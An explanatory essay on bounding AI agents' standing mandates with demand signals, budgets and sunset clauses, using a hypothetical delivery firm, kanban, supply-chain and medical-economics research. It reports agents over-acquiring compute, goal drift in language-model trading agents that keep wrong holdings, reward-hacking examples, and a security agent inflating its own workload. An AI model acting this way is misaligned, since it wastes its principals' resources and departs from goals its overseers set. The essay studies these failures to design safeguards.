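# Bounding the standing duties of AI procurement, security and reliability agents with demand signals, budgets and sunset clauses

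## What a standing mandate is and why it has no stopping point of its own

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a language model, that works toward a goal over many steps with little supervision. Several agents together can run something like a company, in which one may have the lasting job of acquiring resources, another of keeping attackers out, and a third of keeping the systems running. These jobs matter only for what they make possible. An organization loses money on computing power it never uses and on a perfectly secure system that no customer can use. An agent that holds such a job as a permanent duty may keep going after the organization stops benefiting, so designers need ways to bound it. Part of the evidence comes from human organizations, which have the same problem with their departments.

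The *parent objective* is what the organization exists to achieve. An *instrumental mandate* is a standing duty to pursue something valuable only as a means to that objective, such as acquiring computing power or preventing outages. It is convenient because it continues from month to month without a new order. A *unit* is the agent or group of agents that holds one such mandate. The *authorizer* is the person or body that grants the unit its mandate and resources and can renew or withdraw them.

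AI agents run the daily operations of a hypothetical parcel-delivery firm. Its parent objective is to deliver customers' parcels to the right doors on time, at a price that keeps the firm in business. Customers' parcels require 100 arbitrary units of compute (processing capacity) a month for planning routes, tracking vans and answering queries. "Unit" on its own always means an agent, not an amount of compute. A procurement unit buys the compute, a security unit guards the firm's systems and customer records, and a reliability unit keeps the route planner running. The authorizer is a handful of human managers, who wrote a short mandate for each unit: acquire compute, keep the systems secure, and prevent outages.

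### Four limits on an errand

Those words don't specify when a unit has done enough. The omission is easy to miss because people rarely have to state such limits to themselves. Suppose someone sets out to bake a chocolate cake and finds no cocoa powder in the cupboard. Getting cocoa becomes a goal, but a limited one. She needs only a few spoonfuls, and she needs them before the batter goes into the oven. The errand ends when she has the cocoa, or earlier if she decides to make a lemon cake instead. And because the cocoa is for the cake, she shouldn't get it in a way that keeps her from baking the cake, such as spending the butter money on cocoa or breaking the mixer as she rushes to the shop.

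If she cared only about the cake, baking it would have no such limits, and she wouldn't mind if the kitchen burned down once she had finished. The cocoa errand has limits only because it serves another goal. In a restaurant, the last of these limits also protects other cooks' work. A cook who takes eggs for one order has to leave the rest where her colleagues can find them, because their dishes serve the same restaurant as hers.

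The baker keeps track of all this easily because she knows the whole plan. The procurement unit has only one line of it, "acquire compute", which leaves out all four limits. Each of the five ways of bounding a mandate restores one of them.

| Limit | In the cocoa errand | In "acquire compute" | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much | A few spoonfuls | No amount | A budget or quota, which caps what the unit may spend or hold; a satisficing target, which marks a level as good enough |
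| When | Before the batter goes in | At any time | A demand signal, a request from a task that needs compute |
| Until when | Until the cocoa arrives or the plan changes | No end | A sunset clause, which ends the mandate on a set date unless the authorizer renews it |
| What for | This cake, with the eggs and the mixer intact | No purpose | A justification requirement, under which the unit shows how a purchase serves the parent objective |

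The fit is a little looser than a table suggests. A request for compute normally includes a quantity, so a demand signal restores some of the "how much" as well as the "when". A budget and a satisficing target both concern quantity, but a budget stops the unit whether or not it has enough, while a target removes its reason to acquire more.

The managers could write a longer mandate, "acquire the compute that deliveries need". That would restore the purpose to the wording, but the unit would still judge how much compute deliveries need. A unit whose status depends on how much it acquires has a strong incentive to overestimate that amount.

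### The argument for over-accumulation

A missing limit does no harm if the unit would stop anyway. The argument that it would not stop has three premises:

1. Compute helps with nearly any task the firm could take on.
2. The unit's measure of success never saturates: every further purchase raises it.
3. The unit does not bear the cost that its purchases impose on others.

Therefore the unit acquires more compute than the parent objective warrants.

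Suppose that a firm pays $20 for each unit of compute, and that each month the first 100 units earn it $50 each and any beyond that earn nothing. The firm gains most at 100 units, which bring in $5,000 and cost $2,000, for a gain of $3,000. The gain falls to $1,800 at 160 units and to zero at 250. But if managers simply count what the procurement unit acquires, its score is higher at 250 than at 100.

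More generally, the firm gets a benefit $b(x)$ from $x$ units of compute, which cost $c$ each. The procurement unit gets a score $s(x)$, expressed in money, and a fraction $k$ of the cost counts against that score. If both curves are smooth, the firm does best where one more unit adds as much benefit as it costs, $b'(x) = c$. The procurement unit does best where $s'(x) = kc$. If $k$ is zero and $s'(x)$ is always positive, the second equation has no solution, and the unit keeps buying until something outside it, such as an empty account, stops it.

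Premise 2 does more of the work than premise 3. Charge the unit the full $20 but credit it with $25 for everything it buys, and it still never stops. Let the score go flat at 100 instead, and even a unit that pays nothing has no reason to buy the next one. (Nor has it any reason to hand back what it already holds, which turns out to matter.)

Premise 1 looks like the harmless one. It was too harsh to say that compute beyond 100 earns nothing, because orders surge before Christmas, servers fail, and some spare capacity is worth paying for. But however much compute the unit holds, it can accurately describe a future in which a little more would have helped. The other two mandates have the same problem. Each extra login check slightly lowers the chance of a break-in, but drivers have to wait at the screen. A reliability unit can prevent a great many outages by refusing every change to the software.

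Philosophers of AI discuss a much broader version of premise 1 called instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things, such as money and survival, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025) formalizes this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He models an agent that maximizes expected utility as it moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events. Because nobody knows what the agent values, he draws its utilities at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. Each position in the tree lets the agent reach certain lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes, and a position confers more power when the set of reachable lotteries is larger. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set surrounds the smaller one on every side,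 the agent chooses the position with the larger set with probability 1. Tarsney says that more of an all-purpose resource, such as compute, can have this stronger effect, though he adds that the claim requires quite a bit of idealization.

The idealization leaves out that real choices nearly always close some options while opening others. The two sets of lotteries then overlap, but neither contains the other. Tarsney proves that, because of this, no complete ranking by power can predict what a random agent will choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence, and which one counts as more power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are three outcomes. The first kind of influence lets the agent rule out one outcome and face even odds on the other two. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes two outcomes and dreads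 the third prefers the first kind, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that wants only one of the three prefers the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2.

A firm that pays for compute out of the money for new vans faces exactly this trade-off, so premise 1 predicts little for the firm as a whole. It predicts more for the procurement unit, because premise 3 removes the trade-off. Money from somebody else's budget is nearly free to the unit, and with free resources the idealized theorem starts to look like a fair description. However, Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be relatively uninformative about agents in a world of many powers, where grabbing for more is risky. A unit whose colleagues and managers can refuse its orders is in that situation. He also notes that power need not come at anyone's expense. If each friend in a group would accept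 any pizza topping the others proposed, they all have complete power over the pizza. But when units draw on one account, money that one spends is unavailable to the others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference that agents will pursue something because it is useful to them. He separates three claims that the literature tends to conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they will do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Goal Realization does not imply Goal Pursuit, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even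 if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

Premise 1 is a Goal Realization claim and the conclusion about the procurement unit is a Goal Pursuit claim, so the objection applies. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to fill the gap. If a unit is scored on one number and pays for nothing, its incentives leave out most competing considerations, whatever else it may have learned in training. The conclusion is also modest, since it requires only that the firm pay for idle servers. Thorstad's heaviest criticism is of the leap to catastrophe, and the concern about procurement budgets doesn't depend on that leap.

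Much of Thorstad's paper concerns a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, under which most ways of reshuffling an agent's rewards among the possible states favour keeping options open and so avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled ones. He adds that, by the same theorem, most agents would enter any sufficiently large network of harmless states, such as one where they could count sheep for ever. These are good objections to predicting behaviour by counting possible goals. They apply less to the delivery firm, because its managers wrote the goal down and buying compute fulfils it.

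One of Thorstad's examples more closely resembles the procurement unit. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and in new settings with plenty of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a modern language model would do this, and when he suggested the strategy to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it rejected the idea as "inefficient and suboptimal". That reply is evidence that the model can tell keys from chests when someone asks, but it doesn't show whether the model would still act on the difference after collecting several hundred keys.

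### When the means replaces the end

In the argument so far, the unit over-acquires because someone uses a bad measure to score it. It can also over-acquire if it starts with the right objective but the means of achieving it gradually replace that objective.

The classic account concerns human officials. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), Merton argues that a bureaucracy needs reliable conduct to work well, so it instils more devotion to the rules than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge's supports stronger than necessary. The surplus devotion then shifts from the organization's purpose to the details of its rules. Officials come to treat the rules as absolute, adapt badly to cases the rules weren't written for, and end up inefficient for the same reasons that made them efficient. Merton calls this the displacement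 of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

His best-known illustration is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared his intention to become an American citizen in 1927, and the law required five years' continuous residence. Naturalization officials held that the Antarctic voyage had interrupted his residence, even though he had travelled on a ship under the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a base on territory that Americans claimed. They said they had no authority to treat the base as American soil.

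Merton's account applies only partly to a software agent. The sequence he describes carries over. An authorizer who wants dependable behaviour consistently rewards the means, in conditions where the means and the end go together, and later finds out what the agent has learned. The same sequence can occur with any rule that the managers add to restrain a unit. The parts about pensions, promotion by seniority and pride of craft do not carry over, at least not directly, and Merton relied on them heavily to explain where the misplaced devotion comes from. He was also building a theory from illustrations and did not measure how often displacement happens. His officials err toward doing too little for the client, while a procurement unit errs toward buying too much.

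*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how small the initial error can be. Its example uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximize a numerical reward, in a world with three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then reaches the means, where it earns −1 for every step it stays. The means leads to the end, where the agent earns a large reward $M$ before returning to the common state. The right policy is to pass through the means and collect $M$ as often as the waiting allows, but the agent can also stay at the means indefinitely.

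Suppose the designer's reward function is slightly wrong and credits the means with a twentieth of what the end is worth. If $M$ is 1,000 and the wait is about 100 steps, an agent that keeps making the round trip collects roughly 10 per step by the faulty measure, while an agent that stays at the means collects 50. So the agent stays there, and by the true measure it earns −1 per step forever, the worst possible result in this world. Marklund and colleagues prove the general version for their example, in which the faulty reward $\hat r$ is, up to scaling, a mixture $(1-\beta)r + \beta V_*$ of the true reward $r$ and the value $V_*$, which measures how much future reward a state leads to. For any fixed $\beta$ above zero, however small, the agent ends up stuck at the means once $M$ is large enough and the wait is long enough.

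The mistake requires two conditions: the agent cannot return to the rewarding state often, and it can return to a promising but unrewarding state as often as it chooses. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge meets both. An agent must use a ladder to reach a key and finish the level, and one trained on a reward function learned from human feedback stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The delivery firm meets the second condition exactly, since the procurement unit can place an order at any hour. It meets the first more loosely, because parcels come every day, although customers set the pace and the unit can do nothing to increase it. The proof covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a broader theorem to future work.

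They are more confident that the faulty reward itself is common, because people's choices reflect the results they expect. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy, and standard methods of learning from choices do not distinguish between these motives. Similarly, managers who praise the procurement unit for locking in cheap capacity are pleased about the deliveries they expect, but they are rewarding the capacity.

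### Goal drift in AI agents

Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it in a simulation that resembles a temporary mandate. A language model managed a fictional investment firm's portfolio, with one time step for each trading quarter. Its goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but its instructions told it to maximize profit first and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The researchers fixed in advance the step at which the fund would reach that size, and the agent had to use a tool to check whether it had. They made sure that more than 95% of the portfolio was in profitable, high-emission stocks by then, and observed the agent for the next ten steps.

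They scored two kinds of failure on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a baseline run in which the agent had pursued only low emissions. Drift through action means investing new money in the wrong stocks. If the agent invests 80% of its available budget in low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction means failing to sell the high-emission stocks left over from the profit phase. The agent had explicit instructions to sell them.

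All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini, the weakest performer, drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It never misallocated new money in 240 runs, and it showed only slight drift through inaction under the hardest conditions. Across models and conditions, drift through inaction exceeded drift through action, most clearly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Without outside pressure, Haiku bought almost the right stocks throughout, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more stock it failed to sell. Messages from clients and staff urging the fund toward profit increased the drift.

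Arike and colleagues then asked why a longer phase does more damage. To test whether the amount of text alone was responsible, they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift mostly shrank. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, and drift rose as these accumulated. This suggests that the model imitates the pattern in its own record. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If the explanation is right, a mandate that has run for a year is harder for an agent to leave than one that has run for a week, because the agent has a longer record to imitate.

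Two features of the experiment affect how far its results apply to the delivery firm. The test was lenient because the trader knew its larger goal and had an explicit condition for stopping, while a procurement unit told only to "acquire compute" has neither. But the trader also had only two goals to choose between, in a single simulated market, a setup that Arike and colleagues consider too simple to measure drift reliably in stronger models.

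*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation, among them GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. It swapped the goals, so that cutting emissions was the temporary task and profit the main one, and ran temporary phases of 16 and 32 steps followed by ten steps back on the main goal. It scored drift from 0 (everything in the right stocks) to 1 (everything in the wrong ones). The newer models consistently recognized that the temporary phase was over, which GPT-4o mini did not, and most of them drifted little afterwards. The exceptions in the 32-step test were Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which knew the correct goal but did not fully act on it. A model's answer to a direct question about keys and chests cannot reveal this kind of failure.

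The result was more worrying when a newer model took over another model's work. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run the temporary phase and ten further steps, during which it drifted. They then gave the whole record to a newer model for the next ten steps. After a 16-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering consistently returned to a score of 0, and after a 32-step phase only GPT-5.1 did. The others put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but left the old holdings unchanged. The equivalent in the delivery firm would be a new procurement agent that orders sensibly from its first day but keeps paying for every server its predecessor reserved.

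Some of that failure may be due to wording. Menon and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in a related takeover test, where the record showed GPT-4o mini giving way to outside pressure. Only one set specified that the requirement to use the whole budget covered stocks the agent already held. GPT-5-mini recovered fully with that version and struggled with the other, while the wording made little or no difference for most other models. A mandate that covers new purchases but doesn't mention existing stock could be misread in the same way.

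Rewriting the mandate does not reliably fix the problem either. In another experiment, the researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its original instructions to cutting emissions but left the record of its earlier work in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons first mostly switched.

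These results come from at most ten runs per model, with models from 2025 and earlier, and they vary with the setting. When Menon and colleagues moved the takeover test to a simulated emergency room, where the agent orders a queue of patients, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover completely from a record with a temporary phase. The researchers suspect that the simpler task made the difference, because sorting a queue leaves less room for doubt than running a portfolio with many tools. Patients also leave the queue after a while, whereas stocks stay in the portfolio until someone sells them. A procurement unit is more like the trader in both respects.

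## Demand signals and acquisition on request

With a demand signal, the procurement unit no longer estimates how much compute deliveries need. It waits until a downstream task, such as route planning, requests a stated amount. Manufacturers call this *pull*, where a workshop makes or moves a part because the next workshop has asked for it. Under *push*, a workshop acts on a forecast and sends the part on whether or not the next workshop is ready for it.

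Forecasting lets a firm have things ready before anyone needs them, but it leaves the estimate to a unit that gains by overestimating.

### The rule

Let $A(t)$ be everything the unit has ordered up to time $t$, $R(t)$ everything that tasks have requested with proper authorization, and $B$ a fixed buffer, the stock that the unit may hold ahead of requests. The rule is

$$A(t) \le R(t) + B \quad \text{at every time } t.$$

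The totals run from the beginning, so the unit gets the buffer only once. Suppose the delivery firm buys compute as prepaid credits that don't expire, and its tasks request 100 a month. With a buffer of 20, the unit can buy 120 in the first month and 100 each month after that, or 1,220 in a year. If the managers let it add 20 every month to be safe, it can buy 1,440. Orders have to count from the day the unit places them, because otherwise it could place ten while waiting for the first to arrive.

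Reserved servers need a stricter version because they keep costing money after the task that needed them ends. The unit's current holdings should never exceed open requests plus the buffer. When a task ends, its request closes and the unit has to release the server. A rule that covers only purchases would miss the failure that Arike and colleagues saw most often in their simulated fund, where agents bought the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones.

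### Kanban

Toyota adopted a pull system because pushing parts to assembly had filled its factory with them. According to *Section 7. Modernization of Facilities* in Toyota's company history, transport teams used to carry machined parts to the assembly plant whether or not the assemblers needed them. The plant came to look more like a storeroom, yet early in each month it lacked so many particular parts that the assemblers built about half the planned volume. At the end of the month they sped up the conveyor to catch up.

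In the spring of 1954 Toyota's managers read in a trade publication that a Lockheed aircraft plant had saved $250,000 a year with a "supermarket method". None of them had used a supermarket, so they inferred the method from the article. Each process would fetch what it needed from the process before it, as a customer does from a shop. Toyota later added cards, or *kanban*, to carry the instructions.

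*To Pull or Not to Pull* (Hopp and Spearman, 2004) describes the classic kanban system, which uses two kinds of card. Parts travel in standard containers, and each workstation has a stock of incoming parts and a stock of finished ones.

1. A worker starts on a container of incoming parts, takes off its move card and drops the card in a hopper.
2. A material handler collects the move card and goes to the previous workstation to fetch a replacement. The card specifies what to fetch and where. In an example from Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing's *Kanbans*, it sends the handler to position B-2 of the forging department for drive pinions.
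3. Before taking the full container away, the handler removes its production card and puts that on a board.
4. The production card on the board authorizes the previous workstation to make one more container. Its worker needs the card, the incoming parts and a free machine before he can begin.

If the assemblers stop, no cards come back, and everyone upstream soon stops too. The cards physically enforce the acquisition rule, and their number sets the size of the buffer. A workstation with 12 production cards can fill 12 containers before anyone takes one, and then one more for each container that leaves.

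Hopp and Spearman attribute the benefit of pull systems to an explicit limit on work in process, meaning everything that the factory has started but not finished. They define a pull system as one with such a limit, whether or not a customer has ordered anything. They reject the usual explanation, increasingly accepted by the factory managers they taught, that pull means making things to order. By their definition, an older method called base stock counts as push, although it responds only to orders. Each order for a finished item immediately triggers an order for its replacement, even when the shelf is empty, so 500 orders put 500 replacements into production. Under kanban, an order that arrives when the shelf is empty has to wait, because no card is free until a container leaves.

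For the procurement unit, the dispute is about what $R$ counts. If it counts requests that tasks have *filed*, the unit can buy more whenever tasks request more. If it counts requests that the unit has *filled*, the total in stock and on order can never exceed $B$. The second version is safer but slower, since requests have to wait when real need surges. Hopp and Spearman support their case with mathematical models of queues, in which a single cap on the whole line gives the same benefits as cards at every station. They also concede that no real factory is purely one or the other, because managers override the limit when, for instance, a machine downstream breaks.

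### The request(n) rule

Reactive Streams is a software standard for passing data from a program that produces it, the publisher, to one that processes it, the subscriber. A publisher may produce data faster than a subscriber can process it, so the standard lets the subscriber limit how much it receives. Under the rules in ReactiveX's *Package org.reactivestreams*, the publisher sends no items until the subscriber calls `request(n)`, where $n$ is a positive whole number, and it may then send up to $n$ items. Requests add up, so if a subscriber asks for 10 items, receives 4 and asks for 5 more, the publisher may send up to 11 more. Reactive Streams therefore follows the acquisition rule with a buffer of zero. The subscriber can also cancel, which asks the publisher to stop and clean up. If the publisher runs out of data before it has sent everything requested, it must signal that it has finished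 or failed.

The standard lets the publisher treat demand as "effectively unbounded" once the outstanding amount reaches the largest number the format can hold, about 9.2 quintillion. A programmer who doesn't want to manage demand can remove the limit by requesting that number. A route planner with a standing request for "whatever you can get" would remove the procurement unit's limit in the same way.

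A subscriber usually has a reason not to request too much, because it may run out of memory if it does. The documentation advises programmers to request only what the subscriber can safely handle, since the publisher may send all of it. A task in the delivery firm has no such reason if it isn't charged for the compute it requests.

### Delay brings the forecast back

An agent needs no buffer of data that it can fetch in milliseconds. But if compute takes four weeks to arrive, a request made when the need appears is too late for a job due tonight, so somebody has to forecast the need and order in advance.

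Inventory theory has a standard formula for the buffer. If demand averages $d$ a week with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, weeks are independent of one another, and delivery takes $L$ weeks, then

$$B = dL + z\sigma\sqrt{L}.$$

The first term covers what tasks will normally use while the order is on its way. The second covers higher-than-normal use, and $z$ reflects how rarely the firm is willing to run out. A $z$ of 1.64 means running out about one time in twenty. If the delivery firm uses an average of 25 units of compute a week, with a standard deviation of 5, it needs a buffer of about 116 units for a four-week delay and about 33 for a one-week delay.

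The unit could influence the result through every symbol on the right-hand side. It keeps the records, so the managers will probably ask it for $\sigma$. If it reports 15 instead of 5, the four-week buffer rises to 149. The unit also chooses the supplier, and a slow supplier justifies a bigger stock. So the rule takes the judgement about quantity away from the unit only if someone else sets $B$, using figures the unit did not supply.

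Kanban has the same weakness. *Overplanning Factor in Toyota's Formula for Computing the Number of Kanban* (1997) describes how Toyota sets the number of cards from average demand over a collection cycle, inflated by a constant. The average is a forecast, and the constant is a judgment about how wrong that forecast might be. By Toyota's own description, even just-in-time production requires a line already stocked with all the right parts.

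Hopp and Spearman argue that every production system buffers against variability with stock, spare capacity or time, and that managers who refuse to choose will get late deliveries by default. Toyota chose spare capacity, running two ten-hour shifts a day when other carmakers generally ran three shifts. Workers could use the two hours of maintenance time between shifts to make up a shortfall. The delivery firm could pay a cloud provider for the right to extra compute at a few minutes' notice, or let jobs that aren't urgent run overnight. Either would reduce the stock the unit can justify holding.

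### How requests grow on the way up

The requests discussed so far have been honest and accurate, but in a long chain of suppliers even honest requests are usually inaccurate. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analysed the bullwhip effect, a name managers at Procter & Gamble had given to the growth in the variability of orders as they pass up a chain. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and shops' sales of Pampers fluctuated only moderately. Distributors' orders varied considerably more, and the company's orders to suppliers such as 3M varied more still.

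Lee and colleagues began with an imaginary shop where none of this happens. It doesn't use past sales to forecast, its supplier never runs short, placing an order costs nothing extra, and the price never changes. This shop does best to order each week exactly what it sold the week before. Each of the four causes appears when one of these conditions fails.

If the shop does forecast from past sales, it reads a busy week as a sign of more busy weeks. It replaces what it sold and adds something for the expected growth, so its order exaggerates the rise. Suppose that demand follows $D_t = d + \rho D_{t-1} + u_t$, where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of one week's demand carries over to the next, and $u_t$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$. With a delivery delay of $v$ weeks, the variance of the shop's orders is

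$$\mathrm{Var}(D) + \frac{2\rho(1-\rho^{v+1})(1-\rho^{v+2})}{(1+\rho)(1-\rho)^2}\,\sigma^2.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, orders have 1.75 times the variance of sales when there is no delay and about 2.9 times when the delay is four weeks. The supplier then forecasts from these orders, which amplifies the variance again.

Order batching is the second cause. A shop that orders once a month sends its supplier one large order and then nothing until the next month, and many customers order in the same week. Some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. The third cause is price changes, which lead buyers to stock up during a discount and buy nothing afterwards. The last cause is rationing, because buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need.

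The buyers in these models are perfectly rational, so in a firm staffed by AI agents, putting a cleverer agent in each position won't cure the problem. Earlier research had mostly blamed human misjudgement, and Lee and colleagues do not deny that people misjudge. Language models can err too. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) found that agents' orders vary from run to run even when customers' demand does not. But the remedies that follow from the 1997 models change the arrangements around the buyers. Suppliers can look at final sales instead of orders, one party can forecast for the whole chain, and faster delivery helps everyone. The models prove that each cause is sufficient under simplifying assumptions, such as free returns of unsold goods, but don't measure how much each one contributes in practice.

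Margins cause a simpler kind of growth. Suppose the route planner needs 100 units of compute, and its request passes through four links before reaching the procurement unit. Each link adds 20% in case the one below has underestimated, so the request grows to 120, 144, 173 and finally 207 units ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$). The procurement unit buys exactly that amount, with no buffer of its own, and the firm ends up with more than twice the compute it needs.

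If unused credits carried over, the links might eventually notice the surplus and cut their next orders, but capacity that expires at the end of each month doesn't accumulate. The managers can prevent the compounding by requiring every request to include the original figure, 100, and allowing only one margin on top of it. Showing suppliers the final sales works the same way.

### Asking for more than you need

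When supply is short, requesters have a reason to exaggerate their needs. Suppose three tasks need 50 units of compute each, only 100 units are available, and the procurement unit divides them in proportion to orders.

| Orders | What each task receives |
|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 33, 33, 33 |
| 100, 50, 50 | 50, 25, 25 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 33, 33, 33 |

The task that orders 100 gets everything it needs and leaves less for the others. Once the other two also order 100, each task receives what it did at the start, but the orders now total 300. To receive 50, a task must order as much as the other two combined, and three tasks can't all do that. If ordering is free, they have no reason to stop raising their orders.

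In the version that Lee and colleagues analyse, orders do settle down, because buyers aren't sure there will be a shortage and have to pay for whatever they can't sell, but they settle above what buyers would order if supply were plentiful. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), which the same three researchers wrote for managers, describes what happened when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer. Orders surged, and the company couldn't tell real demand from phantom orders. When it lifted the restrictions, many resellers cancelled their orders, leaving it with excess stock and unnecessary capacity that cost millions of dollars.

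General Motors avoided the problem by allocating scarce cars according to dealers' past sales, so dealers couldn't get more cars just by ordering more. Dealers could still increase their allocation by selling more, and if compute were allocated by past use, agents would similarly have a reason to keep their use up. Some computer suppliers make requests progressively more binding. In one common contract, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then has to take the goods. An AI agent can send a thousand requests as easily as one, so restricting cancellations probably matters more for agents than it did for printer resellers.

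### When the unit creates its own demand

No one else requests the security unit's work. The route planner can detect when it is short of compute, but it can't detect an intruder copying customers' addresses or specify a proper defence. The security unit looks for threats, reports them and then deals with them, so its reports serve as requests for its own work. Each report raises $R$, which means the unit can expand its work without limit while still obeying the acquisition rule. The problem is milder for reliability, because drivers complain when the route planner fails and the managers can count the complaints.

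Doctors are in much the same position as the security unit, since they tell patients what treatment to have and then sell it to them. Health economists use the term *supplier-induced demand* for treatment that a patient accepts on a doctor's advice but would refuse if she knew what the doctor knows. *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations* (Fuchs, 1978) found that a 10% increase in surgeons per head in an area of the United States led to about 3% more operations per head. Fees were, if anything, higher where surgeons were plentiful, although ordinary competition would be expected to lower them.

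Surgeons may settle where people need operations. Fuchs tried to account for this by using features that draw surgeons to an area for other reasons, such as being a pleasant place to live. Dranove and Wehner (1994) tested that kind of method in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* by applying it to births, which doctors can hardly be responsible for. It implied that more obstetricians caused more births. They concluded that the method was unreliable, and therefore so was much of the earlier evidence.

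Later researchers looked for changes in doctors' incentives instead. The birth rate in the United States fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982, which threatened obstetricians' incomes. In *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, Gruber and Owings (1996) showed that caesareans, which paid better than normal deliveries, rose more in states where the birth rate fell more. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) found that mothers who were themselves doctors were nearly 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers, and that financial incentives strongly affected other mothers' treatment but made little difference to theirs.

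Economists still disagree about how much treatment doctors induce, and a doctor who recommends more may be right. But the caesarean studies make it hard to believe that doctors induce none, and the last one suggests a remedy, since inducement fails when the person who accepts the advice can judge it. The comparison with software isn't exact, because a security unit has no income to protect and responds to whatever its designers reward. But if they score it on threats found or raise its budget after an alarming report, they give it the doctor's incentive without the professional ethics.

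If the security unit both issues the requests for its work and pays for them, the requests don't limit what it does. The team that runs the route planner could pay for its own protection, and it would object to a login check that keeps drivers waiting. But it would buy too little, because a break-in through the route planner also exposes customer records that belong to someone else, and it would still depend on the security unit to tell it what the danger was. It would be better to have a separate assessor judge each reported threat and issue the request, while the managers pay with money they could otherwise spend on vans. The assessor would neither carry out the work nor gain from recommending it. This arrangement requires an extra employee or agent, and it fails if the assessor and the security unit learn to generate work for each other.

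It would also be too slow during an attack. The security unit needs a fixed allowance it can use immediately. This is again the buffer $B$, and the assessor decides afterwards whether to refill it.

### The cost of running lean

A firm that acquires goods only on request will hold small stocks, which are adequate until something unusual happens. In March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that health workers were running short of protective equipment. The price of surgical masks had risen sixfold since the outbreak began. Hospitals had relied on being able to reorder, and now they were all reordering at once. Export restrictions and factory closures in China also contributed to the shortage, but larger stocks would have given hospitals more time.

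Carmakers had a similar experience with computer chips. They cut their orders when factories closed in the spring of 2020, and chipmakers gave the capacity to electronics firms. When car sales recovered, the carmakers had to wait behind those customers. By 2021 the typical chip buyer that answered a US Commerce Department survey held less than five days' supply, down from 40 days in 2019. AlixPartners, a consulting firm, estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce the industry's output that year by 7.7 million vehicles and its revenue by $210 billion.

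Toyota did better than most at first. After the 2011 earthquake disrupted its supplies, it had required suppliers to keep two to six months' worth of chips, according to a March 2021 Reuters report. Although Toyota invented kanban, it had decided that chips took too long to replace for a few days' stock to be enough. The stock eventually ran down, and Toyota cut its planned worldwide production for September 2021 by 40%.

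A sensible buffer size depends on how the cost of running out compares with the cost of having some left over. In the basic inventory model that Lee and colleagues use, if each missing item costs $p$ and each leftover item costs $h$, the buyer should stock enough to meet demand with probability $p/(p+h)$. If the delivery firm loses $30 of profit for every unit of compute it lacks and wastes $20 on every unit it doesn't use, it should aim to have enough only 60% of the time. If a missing unit would strand a van and cost $980, the firm should aim for 98%.

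The formula requires a probability for each level of demand, and nobody had good estimates of these for masks in 2020. The earlier buffer calculation also assumed constant delivery times, but in a general shortage deliveries slow down just as demand jumps. Since a procurement unit can always cite such an event, the authorizer should decide which disasters the firm will prepare for and quantify that preparation before the unit asks.

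Buying in a panic is also expensive. Britain's National Audit Office reported in November 2020 that the government had spent £12.5 billion on protective equipment between February and July, about £10 billion more than the same items would have cost at 2019 prices. The health department later wrote off £8.7 billion of the value of the equipment it had bought that year, partly because prices had fallen and partly because some of it was unusable or more than the health service needed. Most of the requests behind these purchases were genuine, so a rule that required only a request would have allowed the purchases at any price.

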